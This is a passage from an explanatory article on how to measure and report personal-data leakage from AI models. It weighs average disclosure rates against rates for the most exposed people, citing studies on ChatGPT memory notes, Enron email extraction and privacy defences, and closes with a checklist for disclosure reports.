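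*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found a similar gap in the notes that ChatGPT saves about its users. 28% of the notes contained personal data as European law defines it, but 91% of the participants had at least one such note. For the law's special categories, such as health, the figures were 7% and 54%. Users shared these facts in conversation, so they are not disclosures from training data, but in both cases a small share of items can affect a large share of people.

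The Enron results differ just as much depending on whether you count by prompt or by address. With blank email headers, GPT-J produced about one real address for every 13 prompts, but only 0.4% of the addresses it could have produced.

### The case for reporting the most exposed people

Average leakage can be low even when a model gives some people no protection. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, illustrate this with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame", which reveals whether one particular person's record was in the training data and nothing about anyone else. As the dataset grows, the average leakage approaches zero, but that person's privacy never improves.

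They then looked for the same problem in real models, using 20,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of 50,000 small pictures. They tested how well a membership inference attack could tell which pictures a model had trained on. The attack was allowed to wrongly flag 0.1% of the pictures outside the training data. It identified 4% of the training pictures across the whole collection, but succeeded 99.9% of the time on the most vulnerable picture. The most vulnerable pictures were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a ship on land.

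Training 20,000 models takes too much computation for routine use. To test privacy defences, Aerni and colleagues trained 64 models per defence and inserted 500 pictures into the training data, chosen to be about as vulnerable as the most vulnerable real ones. For the methods below, these were mostly pictures with deliberately wrong labels.

| Training method | Ordinary pictures identified | Vulnerable pictures identified |
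|---|---|---|
| No defence | 13.4% | 100% |
| RelaxLoss, which stops the model from fitting its training data too closely | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| Distillation, which trains a second model on synthetic pictures | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| Differential privacy, tuned for accuracy | 2.2% | 9.5% |

RelaxLoss and differential privacy look equally good on ordinary pictures, but RelaxLoss exposed nearly eight times as many vulnerable pictures as differential privacy did. Distillation had the best average of the five defences the paper set out to test, but nearly the worst result for vulnerable pictures.

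Although the percentages don't apply to language models, and identifying a training picture is different from disclosing a phone number, the argument still holds because exposure is just as uneven among people. The 2.1% recovery rate for all Enron addresses understates the risk to someone whose address occurs 50 times, since the rate for that group was 26.9%.

Later studies have also reported worst cases, but not all define them the same way. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) runs several attacks on models trained on DNA sequences and scores each model by the most successful one. This identifies the attack each model is most vulnerable to, but not the person it exposes most. *TRAP* (2026) judges a defence for fine-tuned language models by worst-case leakage, with tests on student essays, invented job applications and clinical reports.

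### The case for averages

A regulator deciding which model does more harm needs the average disclosure rate, because the highest rate in a test doesn't show how many people are at risk. Suppose one model always discloses one person's address and never anyone else's, while another has a 10% chance of disclosing each person's. The first has the higher maximum rate, but if someone asks once about each of a million people, it exposes one of them and the second exposes about 100,000.

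The highest rate also depends partly on chance. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of disclosing each of 1,000 people's numbers, and the tester asks 20 times about each person. There is a 63% chance that at least one person's number will appear three or more times, an apparent rate of at least 15%, even though that person is no more exposed than the others. The tester should query the people with the highest rates again and report only the new results. Aerni and colleagues had less of this problem because they tested each picture on nearly 20,000 models.

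The two numbers measure different things, so a study should report both. It can also report the share of people whose details are more likely than not to appear within, say, 100 queries. Aerni and colleagues accept that researchers can sensibly measure something between a pure average and the worst imaginable case, but argue that they should state which they are measuring.

### A million people and unequal facts

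Even a rate as low as 3 in 1,806 would mean about 1,700 exposed people in a million with the same risk, or between about 330 and 5,000 given the uncertainty in the rate. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has shown that the rate for old models and Enron addresses applies to the public. A test of 303 people that found no disclosures couldn't rule out nearly 10,000 exposed people in a million.

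The number of people exposed also leaves out what the model disclosed about them. A correct hair colour rarely harms anyone, while a correct home address can put someone in danger. One way to combine such disclosures is to give each kind of fact a weight w and multiply it by the number of disclosures N:

weighted total = Σ w × N

In this invented comparison, a home address counts as much as 100 hair colours.

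| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct hair colours | 9,000 | 2,000 |
| Correct home addresses | 10 | 200 |
| Unweighted total | 9,010 | 2,200 |
| Weighted total | 10,000 | 22,000 |

Model A discloses four times as many facts as Model B, but Model B does more than twice as much harm by this measure. Counting an address as 100 hair colours is a value judgement that no experiment can show to be right. It is more useful to report that Model B is worse if an address counts for more than about 37 hair colours, so that readers can apply their own judgement.

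Legal categories could be a starting point for the weights, but they shouldn't replace them. European law gives special protection to data about health, religion and sexual orientation, but not to home addresses or phone numbers, which were among the facts that most worried the people Staufer and Morehouse surveyed. The same fact can also matter more to one person than to another, as a phone number does to someone in hiding. Hayes and colleagues recommend measuring sensitive kinds of data separately, which lets readers see the unweighted results.

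### What a report should state

A reader needs the following information to interpret a disclosure rate:

- the population, the sampling frame, and how many people declined or didn't reply
- the model version, the dates of the test, and whether web search was on
- the number of people, facts per person, prompts per fact and repeats per prompt
- what counted as a disclosure, with refusals and false statements listed separately
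- the number of disclosures and the number of people tested, overall and in each stratum, along with any weights
- a margin of error that allows for people from the same source, including an upper limit when the test found nothing
- whether the tester fixed the sample size in advance or stopped because of the results
- the result for the control group, after the same number of queries per person
- separate rates for each kind of fact, before any weighting for severity
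- the average rate per person and the rate for the most exposed people, with an explanation of how the tester identified them
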